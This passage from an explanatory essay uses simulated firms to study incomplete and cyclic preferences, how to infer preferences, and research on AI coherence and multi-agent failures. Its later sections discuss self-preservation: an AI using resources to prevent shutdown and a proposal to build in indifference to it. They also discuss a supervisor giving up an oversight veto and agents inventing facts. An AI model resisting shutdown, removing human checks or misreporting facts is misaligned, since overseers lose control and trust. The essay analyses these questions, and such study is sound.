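Wentworth and other critics reply that even an agent that looks ahead may not know which offers will come. Thornley extends his rule to this case by treating accepting anchovy as a gamble on what follows. The agent refuses a gamble only if it prefers another available one. On this view, it still never acts against its own preferences.

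Philosophers disagree about which gambles an agent with gaps in its preferences must prefer, and the pizza deal is an example. When the two cases are equally likely, the deal replaces mushroom with anchovy in one and anchovy with pepperoni in the other. The pair doesn't jointly prefer the new topping to the old one in either case. Yet the deal improves the overall chances, because it turns a 1/2 chance of mushroom into a 1/2 chance of pepperoni. Philosophers call cases with this structure opaque sweetening. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that rationality requires preferring the better chances. The principle they reject permits an agent not to prefer the new gamble, as long as keeping the old one can't lead to an outcome it likes less than what the new one would have given it.

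John and David don't need to settle this because the deal raises each man's expected utility, but a single agent with gaps in its preferences does need to settle it. The argument for completing preferences is therefore stronger for real committees than for individuals who only resemble committees.

Thornley's reply is also weaker for a real committee. Suppose the packaging firm is at 00 and can change only one package at a time. A single planner with the firm's incomplete preferences would see that 11 is better than 00 and set off through 01. In the committee, though, A can veto that move and will, because it expects B to refuse to go on from 01, where B gets 0.9, to 11, where B would get 0.2. The firm is therefore stuck at 00 even though both heads look ahead perfectly. It needs a binding contract that commits B to going on to 11. A would also want compensation for one bad period at 01,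 which B could afford because it gains 0.8 in that period.

Wentworth and Petersen also disagree about what counts as completing a preference. A planner that sets out for 01 will then act as if it ranked 01 above 11. Wentworth objects that Petersen's account only moves the completion to the start, and that anyone predicting the agent needs to know what it will do, not which other plans it might have chosen. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we haven't learned that it prefers hay. Both points seem right. Wentworth's matters for predicting the rest of a run, and Petersen's for predicting what the agent will do if it starts again with the same options.

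For an organization, then, the outcome depends mostly on whether its members can make binding agreements without too much difficulty. Two departments under one owner can often write the payment into a budget. Agreement is harder when neither side knows what a change is worth to the other. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, without an outside subsidy, no bargaining procedure can in general guarantee that a buyer and a seller in that position will complete every sale that would benefit both. So even clever and far-sighted members may leave some gaps in the organization's preferences.

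Whether filling a preference gap helps also depends on which offers come later. Suppose a short-sighted firm must pick plan X or plan Y. Half the time, picking Y would lead to an offer of a better X, and half the time, picking X would lead to an offer of a better Y. Thornley points out that a designer who fixes the firm's choice in advance gains nothing, because the firm misses the better version half the time either way. Wentworth doubts that offers balance like this when many kinds of trade are possible. If one sequence is more likely, the designer can reduce the misses by making the firm prefer the plan that more often leads to a better offer, but has to know which plan that is.

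## How an observer could tell the cases apart

Even an observer who knows what a firm would do in every situation can't work out from that alone what the firm wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why this is true of any agent that may make mistakes.

In their account, an agent has a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the agent's biases and errors. The observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward function can explain it, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward function and produces the same behaviour regardless.

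The help-line firm alternates between 00 and 11, but stays at 01 or 10 if it starts there. At least four explanations fit.

| What the heads want | How they choose |
|---|---|
| A high payoff for the firm | Each takes the option they expect to be best, assuming that the other department won't change |
| A low payoff for the firm | Each makes the same assumption but takes the option that serves their goal worst |
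| To make exactly the moves they make | Without error |
| Nothing | By fixed rules |

Watching the firm for longer won't distinguish the four explanations, because they all predict the same move from every configuration. But a consultant who believed the heads wanted a low payoff would recommend 11, the worst configuration.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not clearly single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the firm's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. It takes only a line or two more to add that the heads want to do exactly what they do, or that they want nothing. A third explanation, that they want a low payoff and pursue it perversely, is the sensible explanation with two minus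 signs added. The sensible explanation can therefore be at most a few lines shorter than any of these three.

Simplicity may even count against a sensible account of a human being. Such an account has to specify the strength of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this detail makes the sensible account longer than the degenerate ones, but their argument is informal.

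### Assumptions that restore the inference

The missing information has to come from assumptions about the agent's goals or planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

An observer can rule out the odd explanations of the help-line firm by assuming that each head takes the option they believe is best, that each head's ranking depends only on the configuration, and that the rankings stay the same when someone changes the firm's procedure. None of these assumptions follows from the firm's behaviour. Economists who infer preferences from choices often also assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, which would lead them to conclude that the firm wants to oscillate.

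An observer who can look inside the agent may need to assume less. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting very confidently. Alice has a hand that only an unlikely pair of cards can beat, and she calls his bet. Two opposite goals could explain the call. She may want money and judge Bob's hand by the cards on the table, which suggest that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge his hand by his confidence, which suggests that he will win.

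If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to find out whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided the variables mean what their names suggest. An observer can read a simulated firm's incentive weight w in the same way. For a real firm, the nearest equivalents are bonus contracts and meeting minutes, which may not describe how managers actually decide.

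We can also learn what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. Assuming her goals don't depend on what she knows, this changes her knowledge but not her goals.

### Five interventions

An observer who can change a firm's procedure can use the same idea. The table gives the predictions for four firms from the earlier examples, under the three assumptions above. In the help-line firm that is stuck at 10, the departments take turns. When the observer permits joint changes, the heads can agree to change both choices at once, but they keep the rights they already had.

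| Intervention | Help lines, oscillating | Packaging, cycling | Help lines, stuck at 10 | Packaging with two vetoes, at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer two configurations on one menu | Both heads choose 00 over 11 | The heads disagree about every step of the cycle | Both heads choose 01 over 10 | The firm keeps 11 if it has 11, and 01 if it has 01 |
| Make the departments move in turn | Stops at 01 or 10 | Keeps cycling | No change | No change |
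| Permit joint changes | Moves to 01 | Keeps cycling | Moves to 01 | No change |
| Restart from another point | Stays at 01 or 10, otherwise oscillates | Joins the same cycle | May end at 01 | Ends at 01 from 10 or 01 |
| Charge a small fee for each change | Keeps paying | Keeps paying | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

Moving in turn separates the two restless firms, because it keeps the departments out of each other's way but doesn't change what they want.

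Charging a fee, the test based on money-pump arguments, doesn't tell the cases apart. Both firms pay when the fee is below 0.3 and stop when it is between 0.3 and 0.4. The head of A no longer thinks it worthwhile to open a help line at 00, so B opens one alone and the firm settles at 01. In the packaging firm, B no longer thinks it worthwhile to leave 11. A firm that stops paying may therefore have a consistent ranking, or cyclic preferences too weak to justify the fee.

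Restarting is a poor test for the two firms that don't move, because where each one ends up depends on where it starts. The menu is a better test, because the help-line firm takes 01 as soon as both heads can choose it, while the firm with two vetoes keeps what it has. As before, slightly improving the alternative then shows whether the refusal reflects a gap or a tie.

The observer must offer the menu to the people who normally decide, under their usual approval rules. If the owner of the packaging firm chooses instead, the choice shows what the owner prefers but gives little evidence about the firm's usual decision procedure.

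None of these results would rule out the explanation that the heads want whatever they do under each procedure. To reject it, we have to assume that their rankings stay the same when the procedure changes, which could be false in a firm whose managers resent being reorganized.

### What the accounts of real firms can show

Outsiders can rarely rearrange a firm, but they may have records of its prices, inputs and outputs. In 1984 the economist Hal Varian described a test of whether such records fit profit maximization at all. It does not require any knowledge of the firm's technology. It assumes that a plan the firm used in one year was also available in the others, and that the firm couldn't affect prices. At each year's prices, the plan the firm chose must then earn at least as much as any plan it chose in another year:

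p_t · y_t ≥ p_t · y_s for every pair of years t and s

Here p_t lists the prices in year t, and y_t lists the quantities, with outputs positive and inputs negative. Profit is the sum of each quantity times its price. Suppose a bakery has two years of records.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a loaf | $2 | $3 |
| Hourly wage | $10 | $10 |
| Hours of work | 10 | 8 |
| Loaves | 80 | 60 |
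| Profit | $60 | $100 |
| Profit if it had used the other year's plan | $40 | $140 |

The bakery fails the test because it could have earned $40 more in year 2 by repeating what it did in year 1. It baked less even though the price of bread had risen. If it had used 12 hours to bake 88 loaves in year 2, it would have earned $144 and passed. Varian showed that whenever a firm's records pass, there is some possible technology for which every recorded choice maximized profit.

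Passing is weak evidence, though, because the test compares the firm's plans only with each other. A bakery that repeated the same plan every year would pass even if a far better one existed, and so would a firm stuck at 000.

Failing the test doesn't show incoherence either. The bakers may have wanted shorter hours, or lost an oven. If neither the technology nor the prices changed and they cared only about profit, they made a poor choice, but an observer can't tell from the records whether bad coordination or a disagreement caused it. If the payoffs in the earlier examples were profits, both the oscillating help-line firm and the cycling packaging firm would fail the test.

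Allen Featherstone and colleagues applied tests of this kind to 289 Kansas farms in 1995. The records didn't fit strict profit maximization. This is evidence against the combination of that objective and the tests' assumptions about technology. A farmer who also cared about risk or free time could fail the tests and still have consistent preferences.

Measuring how much a firm loses requires stronger assumptions. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although customers in some places are much more sensitive to price than customers in others. Suppose a product costs a chain $1. If a 1% higher price always reduces sales by about 2% in one store and 3% in another, the most profitable price is $2 in the first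 store and $1.50 in the second. A chain that charges the same price in both must earn less than it could in at least one of them.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated how sensitive each store's customers were to price and compared actual prices with the most profitable ones. They estimated that the median chain gave up about $16 million a year in profit. This is good evidence of a suboptimal policy if the chain's objective is the profit in their model. But people in the industry often explained uniform pricing by concern for the brand's image as well as managerial inertia. If customers would resent different prices in different towns, a uniform price could be best in the long run. And a chain that always prefers one price everywhere isn't incoherent, no matter how much profit it gives up.

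A more direct way to find out whether managers have overlooked an option is to show it to them. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues did this in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), an experiment in which they provided free management consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and they concluded that the owners had mainly lacked information about the better practices. This experiment is closer to the menu test than any evidence from a firm's accounts. The owners adopted practices they could have adopted before, which suggests poor search rather than a different goal, although the consultants also helped to implement them.

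### A survey of intelligence and coherence

Researchers who ask whether AI systems are coherent have mostly used other measures, which don't all test the same thing. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein surveyed people to test the assumption that more intelligent systems are more coherent. This assumption underlies the fear that a superintelligent system would relentlessly pursue the wrong goal.

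He recruited 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six different people ranked them by coherence. None of the participants knew the hypothesis. Within each category (living creatures, organizations and models), entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

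The raters ranked intelligence fairly similarly but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein had asked them about coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far it is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

A firm that carefully balances profit, growth and staff welfare may have a utility function that outsiders find hard to describe, without undermining itself. A thermostat's goal is easy to describe. Raters who looked for one obvious goal would therefore rate the thermostat as more coherent than the firm, while raters who looked for self-defeating behaviour might see no difference. Sohl-Dickstein raises a related possibility, that people understand less of what intelligent creatures do and mistake this for incoherence. He calls his survey a pilot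 study, and it is best read as evidence about how a small group of experts uses the word "coherent".

### Incoherence as variable error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the paper's authors. They gave an AI model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

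Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The measure called error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface.

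The clearest result was that variance made up more of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held across tasks and between longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, variance's share of the error fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, a trend the paper describes as noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models got larger, so variance's share rose.

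In a summary of the paper, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

That conclusion depends on what the measure can detect. In the programming tasks, the model gets a 1 for each software test its code passes and a 0 for each it fails. If it passes a given test in a fraction q of its attempts, the bias² is (1 − q)², the variance is q × (1 − q), and their sum is 1 − q. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by this sum, which is q. So for any single test the model sometimes fails, its error-incoherence equals its pass rate.

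The same arithmetic applies to simulated firms, such as ten copies of the firm whose three choices form a ring, with a low peak at 000 and the best configuration at 111. The copies share one objective and one way of searching, but may start from different configurations. Each choice counts as right if it is 1.

| Where the ten firms end | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
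| Five at 000, five at 111 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One at 000, nine at 111 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Every firm in the table ranks 111 above 000, yet the firms that always get stuck at the poor peak score as perfectly coherent, and the group that nearly always finds the best configuration scores as highly incoherent.

The measure can also miss preferences that really are cyclic. If the packaging firm starts at 00 and its departments take turns, with B first, it returns to 00 every four turns. An observer who always checks it after 100 turns will always find it at 00. The variance is then zero, so the firm scores as perfectly coherent. An observer who checks at random times finds all four configurations equally often, and the score rises to 0.5.

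Error-incoherence measures whether an agent's errors repeat, not whether any utility function fits its choices. That is still useful to know. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Someone who knows that a model's errors vary can therefore correct many of them by asking again and averaging the answers, at least where a wrong answer does no lasting harm.

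As a model improves on a test that it sometimes fails, its error-incoherence on that test rises automatically, which makes comparisons between small and large models hard to interpret. The comparison of longer and shorter attempts at the same programming tasks is more convincing because their scores were similar. If two sets of attempts have the same average pass rate, a higher share of variance means that the failures are spread over more tests instead of recurring on the same ones.

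Critics have raised other objections. The measure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the errors are, and a very dangerous system could make few errors, nearly all of them variable. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything would score 0, though it pursues no goal. Some good strategies also require variety, such as bluffing at random in poker. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they need tasks with a clear target, which limits what they can say about open-ended goals. Their tasks can show how a model fails at what people asked it to do, but they can't rule out that it would consistently pursue something else in situations unlike any of them.

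### Testing the preferences that models state

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) came much closer to testing coherence in the expected-utility sense. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position.

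One test of transitivity checked whether a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets of three, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. A single utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models, and the utilities that larger models assigned to lotteries were closer to the expected utility of the outcomes.

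Mazeika and colleagues' evidence on completeness is weaker. They treated more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences, but the models had to answer "A" or "B" and couldn't decline to rank two options. If someone forced the firm with two vetoes to choose between 11 and 01, the recorded choice would hide the fact that the firm doesn't rank them.

Two papers from 2026 partly support the finding of coherence. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven newer models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted about 94% of held-out choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports high transitivity, and found that every model satisfied monotonicity, which roughly means preferring more of a good thing to less. But it warns that a model can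 be coherent about the economic content of a choice and still respond to features that should make no difference.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents the strongest challenge. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, and researchers usually treat this as noise around a single ranking. If the noise affects every option alike, the choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that picks X over Y 80% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time should pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. The paper found significant violations in every model and dataset it examined, and concluded that no single ranking with this kind of noise can explain them.

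A model that switches between rankings would break the rule. Suppose it answers each question using a ranking picked at random from those of the three managers in the voting example (X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y). It then chooses X over Y two thirds of the time and Y over Z two thirds of the time, but X over Z only one third of the time. No single ranking fits the answers as a whole, even though each answer comes from a consistent ranking.

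The violations don't by themselves refute Mazeika and colleagues, who let noise differ between outcomes. Suppose a model's utilities for X, Y and Z average 2, 1 and 0, but its utility for Z varies far more than the others. It could pick X over Y 84% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time, yet pick X over Z only 69% of the time. That breaks the rule even though the ranking hasn't changed. To tell uneven noise from a change in ranking, researchers need to compare how well each explanation predicts new answers, or find out what makes a model switch rankings.

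A model's answers may also be coherent but have little to do with what it does. Mazeika and colleagues found some connection when they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But these are still questions about which outcome the model would choose.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the preferences also worked as incentives. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome it was written for, and preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

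The models could have done better work, since a direct appeal to try hard produced the preferred version 77% of the time. They also took some account of the consequences, because quality fell when winning would fund something harmful. The models may not have believed that the sponsor existed, and a preference can guide choices between outcomes without affecting effort. Even so, the experiment shows why an observer can't rely on stated rankings alone. The heads of the help-line firm would also give perfectly consistent answers to a questionnaire, but an observer couldn't tell from those answers that the firm was switching between its two worst configurations.

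## What each reading implies for AI systems made of many parts

The forecast that capable AI systems will act as coherent maximizers owes most to two writers. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems of any design will come to represent their goals as utility functions and will try to behave as rational economic agents. Yudkowsky argued from decision theory in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Extended to a system with many parts, the argument has four steps:

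1. An agent with incoherent preferences loses things it values.
2. A capable enough system finds such losses and removes their cause.
3. A system made of many parts counts as one agent.
4. A capable enough system of many parts will therefore act as an expected-utility maximizer.

Omohundro illustrates the loss with a traveller who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes money on taxis. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats the example. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley objects that no theorem guarantees a loss like this for every departure from expected utility. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) presents the idea that capable systems will remove the cause of such losses, and treats any irrationality in a system as an opportunity for self-improvement.

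The simulated firms are mostly relevant to the claim that many parts make one agent. The help-line firm pays for every round trip between 00 and 11, but each head ranks the configurations consistently, so there is no incoherent preference to remove. The packaging firm's decision procedure does have cyclic preferences, but neither head gains by acting alone to stop the cycle. An outsider can see that both firms waste money, but no one in either firm loses money because their own preferences are inconsistent.

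### A pressure towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace defends a weaker claim than Omohundro's. She accepts Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, but replies that coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She argues that an agent whose actual preferences conflict has a reason to change, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits everything it does.

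Grace imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. The other wants an outing, but one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in, so they stay parked too. She expects the second couple to settle the argument eventually and drive off, so knowing about their conflict helps predict what their car will do.

Grace describes three ways in which the pressure toward coherence could act. An agent may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or more coherent competitors may displace it. According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the incoherence, can change its own preferences, and stands to lose enough to make the problem a priority. It must also take the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing the money was fine because each trade was. The pressure may often be too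 weak to matter. Grace points out that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, although she adds that well-designed computers have sometimes quickly matched what took humans that long.

A system of many parts can fail these conditions even when every part is intelligent. The heads of the packaging firm know all four configurations and can predict each other's next move, but only the owner can change what the firm rewards. Pressure on such a system has to act mainly through its makers or competitors. In Grace's example, a person refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and an AI assistant then buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The assistant's preferences are consistent, so it has no reason of its own to change, but the person has a reason to change it because the two together could have done better.

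Some writers doubt that the pressure leads to maximizers at all. DragonGod argues in *Contra “Strong Coherence”* that neither humans nor other animals maximize a fixed utility function, and that deep learning is unlikely to produce systems that do. On this view, values are context-dependent influences on decisions, and an agent can keep them from interfering with each other without merging them into one. One commenter largely agreed, and added that to become a maximizer in every respect, an agent would have to change itself in ways its present preferences oppose.

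Another commenter replied that agents who never remake themselves might still build maximizers. A firm could easily do this. An owner tired of two quarrelling departments can give both packages to a single agent with a single target instead of reconciling the departments.

### When the parts share an aim and coordinate badly

The help-line firm's behaviour is consistent with the forecast, because both heads already maximize the same utility function as well as their beliefs allow. If they take turns, the firm's average payoff rises from 0.35 to 0.7 or 0.8. The firm then pursues its goals at least twice as well, although nobody's goals have changed.

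Whether that is good depends on the goals. Suppose the payoff measured how much money an AI system could obtain by fraud. At 10, the system would be suboptimal, because it would get 0.7 when it could get 0.8, but it would be nearly as dangerous as a perfect maximizer. An incoherent system can also be dangerous. By most accounts people have inconsistent preferences, yet they have done more damage to other species than any organism with simpler and steadier aims. The "hot mess" finding that models' errors vary more over longer attempts suggests that incoherent systems will be less effective, but a system that fails in a different way each time may still succeed often enough to do harm.

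Good coordination can be hard to find even when every part is very capable. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Daniel Bernstein and colleagues studied agents that share one payoff, act over several periods and each see only part of what is happening. They proved that finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete (complete for nondeterministic exponential time), even with two agents, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

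The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of periods. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions in every period, and each privately sees one of two signals between periods. A policy specifies an action after every sequence of signals. With three periods there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 such sequences, counting the empty one at the start, so each agent has 2^7 = 128 policies and the pair has 16,384. With five periods, each agent has about 2.1 billion policies and the pair has more than 4 billion billion.

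An agent acting alone can work backwards from the last period, choosing the best action in each situation separately, instead of searching through whole policies. Two agents, A and B, can't do this because A's best action depends on what B will do, which depends on signals that A hasn't seen.

The theorem is about the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. It also assumes that the agents can't tell each other everything. If sharing every signal were immediate and took no resources, they would face the same problem as a single agent who saw all the signals. But the theorem still limits what the forecast can claim, because a system of many parts could have one objective and extremely capable parts, and still regularly miss the best joint action. Someone who predicts its behaviour by working out the best joint action will often be wrong, and the mistake won't be evidence that the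 system's preferences are incoherent.

### When the preferences run in a circle

According to the forecast, capable systems will repair faults such as cyclic preferences, but there are several ways to repair them. The academic with three job offers can get a consistent ranking by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each reversal puts a different job at the top. The owner of the packaging firm can end the firm's cycle by deciding how much weight each brand deserves, and that decision determines whether 11 or 01 is best.

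Grace says in a note that the right way to correct incoherent preferences isn't obviously well defined. She guesses that a reformed agent will resemble the original, with less internal conflict. An agent that doesn't mind whether a red ball costs ten blue balls or fifteen is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. This seems reasonable, and if it's right, bizarre objectives are less likely. But it doesn't help us choose between 11 and 01, since each looks like a less conflicted version of the packaging firm.

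Someone who expects a system to repair its cycles can therefore predict that it will become more effective without knowing what it will become more effective at. As Grace puts it, two people who want to go to different places and keep changing drivers won't get as far in any direction as either would alone. If the packaging firm stopped cycling, it would have more effect on the world without either department becoming more capable.

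This makes safety tests harder to interpret. Tests of a system whose parts still partly cancel each other out show how it behaves in that state. They provide little evidence about which part's aims would prevail after a repair, and that may depend on who or what makes the repair. A developer would presumably choose the objective it originally wanted. If the parts negotiate, the result depends on their bargaining power. Competition would favour whatever helps a system survive. Grace expects it to push systems towards consistency about resources that are useful for survival, even if they are inconsistent about other things.

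### When the preferences have gaps

A committee whose members hold vetoes may never need to become a maximizer, because Thornley's rule lets it keep the gaps in its preferences without accepting a sure loss. But if its members can make enforceable deals, Wentworth and Lorell expect them to trade their vetoes until the committee acts on one objective.

Such deals might be easier to enforce between AI agents than between department heads. A developer can write an agreement between two agents into the program that runs them, so that neither can break it. But the developer can also forbid side payments, or keep the agents from learning what each other's concessions are worth.

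Gaps in preferences can be useful for safety, because vetoes make a system cautious. If a human supervisor holds one of the vetoes and agrees to stop approving each action in return for faster work, the deal may benefit everyone involved, but it also removes a check on the system. Thornley has proposed building gaps into AI agents on purpose. An agent with no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later would have no reason to use resources to prevent or hasten shutdown. This safeguard would be less reliable if the pressure to fill gaps is strong.

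### How far teams of AI agents resemble firms

Firms consist of people with careers, rivalries and private information, while a developer can build a whole team from copies of one model and give them all the same instruction. The agents can send each other everything they know in seconds. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) adds that developers can create more agents that share a long-term memory, which has no exact equivalent in human organizations. Redesign is also easier, because a firm has to renegotiate its bonuses to change the incentive weight w, while a developer may only have to edit a prompt.

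These differences weaken the analogy where it depends on conflicting interests. A developer who sees two agents undoing each other's work can rewrite their instructions the same day. Lasting cycles and vetoes therefore seem less likely in a team of agents that serves one developer than in a firm.

They do much less to prevent failures among parts that want the same thing. Suppose the heads of the help-line firm are identical copies of one program, and nothing tells either copy which department it runs. If the program always gives the same answer to the same question, both copies open a line or neither does, and the firm gets 0.4 at best. If each copy opens a line with probability p, independently of the other, the firm's expected payoff is

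0.4 × (1 − p)² + 1.5 × p × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p²

The 1.5 is the sum of 0.7 and 0.8, the payoffs when only one copy opens a line. The best p is about 0.44, which gives an expected payoff of only 0.55. The copies need something that makes them different, because agreeing perfectly about goals and knowing perfectly how the other one thinks don't help them here. If each copy knows which department it runs, both can work out that B should open the line, and the firm gets 0.8.

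*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compares failures among language-model agents with those in human teams. The failures are often similar, but can be more common among the agents because they think differently from people. The paper separates incompetent failures, in which agents are unreliable, from competent ones, in which agents pursue their own goals so well that the group suffers. The first kind is closer to the help-line firm, and the second is closer to the packaging firm.

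The firm simulations are therefore a better guide to how AI teams might fail to coordinate than to how they might disagree. The exception is a team whose agents work for different people, since those agents can inherit all their users' conflicts.

### Experiments with one shared task

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven popular frameworks in which language-model agents take on roles and exchange messages. It draws on more than 200 tasks and six expert annotators to classify failures, and collects 1,642 records of runs. Depending on the framework, 41% to 86.7% of the runs failed. The failures fall into three groups: badly specified tasks or roles, agents at odds with one another, and poor checking of results.

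Changing a system's design while keeping the same model improved its results by up to 15.6%. The redesign didn't give the agents new goals, so this supports the verdict of suboptimality. It is stronger evidence than high failure rates, which don't by themselves show that teamwork was to blame, because a single agent might have failed at the same tasks. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't be enough to fix these systems. Their experiments can't settle that, because they don't measure how much a far better model would have improved results without a redesign.

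*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of AI agents with single agents. It tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Agents worked alone, worked separately and had their answers merged, reported to an orchestrator, debated as peers, or combined an orchestrator with conversation between peers. Teams and single agents had the same total budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

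| Tasks | Success of one agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied greatly. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and an orchestrator could combine their findings. In one of the Minecraft tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted a wall. A team split the same task between one agent that researched the recipe, another that checked an inventory every agent could already see, and a third that did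 the crafting.

The NK model helps explain this contrast. Financial analysis resembles a landscape on which one department's choices barely affect the value of another's, so dividing the work does little harm. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, so dividing them assigns interdependent choices to different agents. The analogy isn't exact, because part of the performance loss came from the fixed token budget. Agents in a team used tokens on messages that a single agent could use on the task.

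More communication didn't always help. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, affected 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator alone, 3.2% with peer debate alone, and 12.4% with both.

More capable models generally did better in every structure, but Kim and colleagues report that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of a task. The evidence for this threshold is mixed. The threshold correctly predicted 15 of 16 comparisons on software repair and command-line tasks, but peer debate improved results on office work, where a single agent was already well above it. The effect is also no longer significant in their statistical model once they allow for having only six sets of tasks.

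If the threshold is real, better models will increasingly make teams unnecessary for tasks of this kind. That would indirectly favour the forecast, since a single agent doesn't have to coordinate with other agents.

Both studies measure teams against a standard of success that the researchers set in advance, so a low score can only show that a team was suboptimal by that standard. To find cyclic preferences, researchers would have to record whether a team kept undoing and redoing the same changes, and then check whether it stopped when its agents took turns.

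### Do more capable agents coordinate better?

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) gave two agents different private views of a problem that either could have handled alone with all the facts. Pairs did worse than a single agent that could see everything. Some agents made up facts that appeared in neither view, and others never asked their partner for the information they lacked. The two agents had no conflict of interest, so they were a team in Radner and Marschak's sense, with one payoff and divided information. They fell short even though they could talk, although the theorem about decentralized control might suggest that the main obstacle is being unable to communicate.

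Adding agents to a team run on one model can improve its performance at first and then reduce it. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams running Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% on abstract algebra questions with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The paper attributes the decline to coordination overhead, because it remained when the agents' context length was fixed. The unrounded percentages match 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. If the test had 51 questions, the fall from four agents to eight was only four answers, which could easily be chance. The pattern is more credible because it also appeared in other subjects and with another model.

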